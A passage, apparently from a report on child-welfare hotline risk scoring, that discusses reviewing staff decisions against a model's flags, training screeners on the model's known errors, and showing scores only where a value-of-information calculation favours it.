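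Reviewing agreements is difficult because they are numerous and mostly sound. If an agency read 100 of the 150 flagged referrals that staff investigated, it could expect to find about 23 unnecessary investigations. If it also read 100 of the 726 unflagged referrals that staff closed, it could expect to find only about four missed cases. At half an hour per file, reading these 200 files would take 100 hours. To find more of the missed cases, reviewers could add files from just under the threshold, as in the shadow run, and files on families who were reported again soon afterwards.

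As in the shadow run, reviewers should not see the score. Staff also need to trust the purpose of the review. Veale recommends following up the figures with interviews that do not seem to blame staff for disagreeing, and training supervisors to pass on what staff have noticed. Reviewing cases where staff agreed with the tool on the same terms as cases where they disagreed would also show them that following the tool is not automatically safe.

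### Training on the model's known mistakes

A shadow run gives the agency a set of real cases with the model's score, the staff's decision and the reviewers' conclusion for each. Trainers can remove the names and have new screeners decide these cases with the score on the screen. For example, a trainee who follows a score of 19 then learns that it was based on the record of a man who had moved out, and that the caller had said so.

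The Ministry of Social Development listed the kinds of error its social workers would need to watch for, and caseworker training could be based on that list. A model may miss a mother's severe postnatal depression, a violent adult who has just joined the household, or records held under another name. It may overstate the risk where a parent has recovered from addiction, or where relatives give practical help that no database records.

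Trainees would learn to distrust the tool if every practice case contained a mistake, so the share of wrong flags in the exercise should be about the same as in the shadow run, for example three in ten. The exercise should also include unflagged families who needed help. Teaching the NASA students about automation errors did not reduce their omission errors, so trainees probably need to spend the most time practising how to notice cases the tool failed to flag.

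Such training is fairly cheap once the reviews exist, though someone has to disguise the families so that local staff do not recognise them. The collection also goes out of date whenever developers replace the model. The strongest test would be to train a randomly chosen half of the staff first, then compare how often each half follows wrong scores in live cases.

### Showing the score only where it helps

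Instead of displaying every score, an agency could display it only for the kinds of case in which it improves decisions. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, call this *selective disclosure*. For each kind of case they estimate

value of information = expected loss without the advice − expected loss with the advice

The loss is a penalty for a wrong decision. Advice is worth showing if the value is positive. If the agency can show it in only some cases, it should start with those where the value is highest.

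When the hotline results are scored this way, the answer depends on how bad the agency considers each kind of mistake. The table gives the total loss if a missed case counts the same as an unnecessary investigation, and if it counts five times as much.

| Referrals | Weight of a missed case | Loss, score hidden | Loss, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 94 | 74 |
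| Flagged | 5 | 220 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 174 | 194 |

If a missed case and a needless investigation count equally, showing staff the model's flags gains nothing, but showing them that a family has not been flagged helps, because it spares 30 families an investigation and leads to ten missed cases. If a missed case counts five times as much, the agency should show only the flags. The better choice changes at a weight of three, where ten missed cases are as bad as 30 needless investigations. Managers have to choose the weight, because no statistical method can determine how many needless investigations are as bad as one missed case.

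Hiding only the low scores would not work for long, since staff would soon realise that a blank means a low score. Veale's advice to replace scores below the threshold with "Ineligible" in the newborn programme has the same limitation, although his aim was to store less information about families. The rule that Giacchetta and colleagues propose avoids this problem because it depends only on what staff can already see, such as the type of allegation, so they learn nothing new about the score from a blank.

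To estimate the value of information, an agency needs decisions on comparable cases with and without the advice, and a way to judge which decisions were correct. A shadow run supplies only the decisions made without the advice, while a holdout supplies both kinds. But dividing the cases by type leaves fewer in each group, which can make the estimates less reliable, and a rule based on poor estimates can do worse than never showing the score. Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the rule can do, and this limit depends on the size of the estimation errors.

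They also tested the idea in two user studies, neither in casework. People sometimes made better decisions when the learned rule chose when to show advice than when they chose for themselves, but the advantage varied with the task. One possible reason is that people followed advice less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it. Hotline screeners might likewise pay less attention to a score that appears automatically than to one they have decided to look up.
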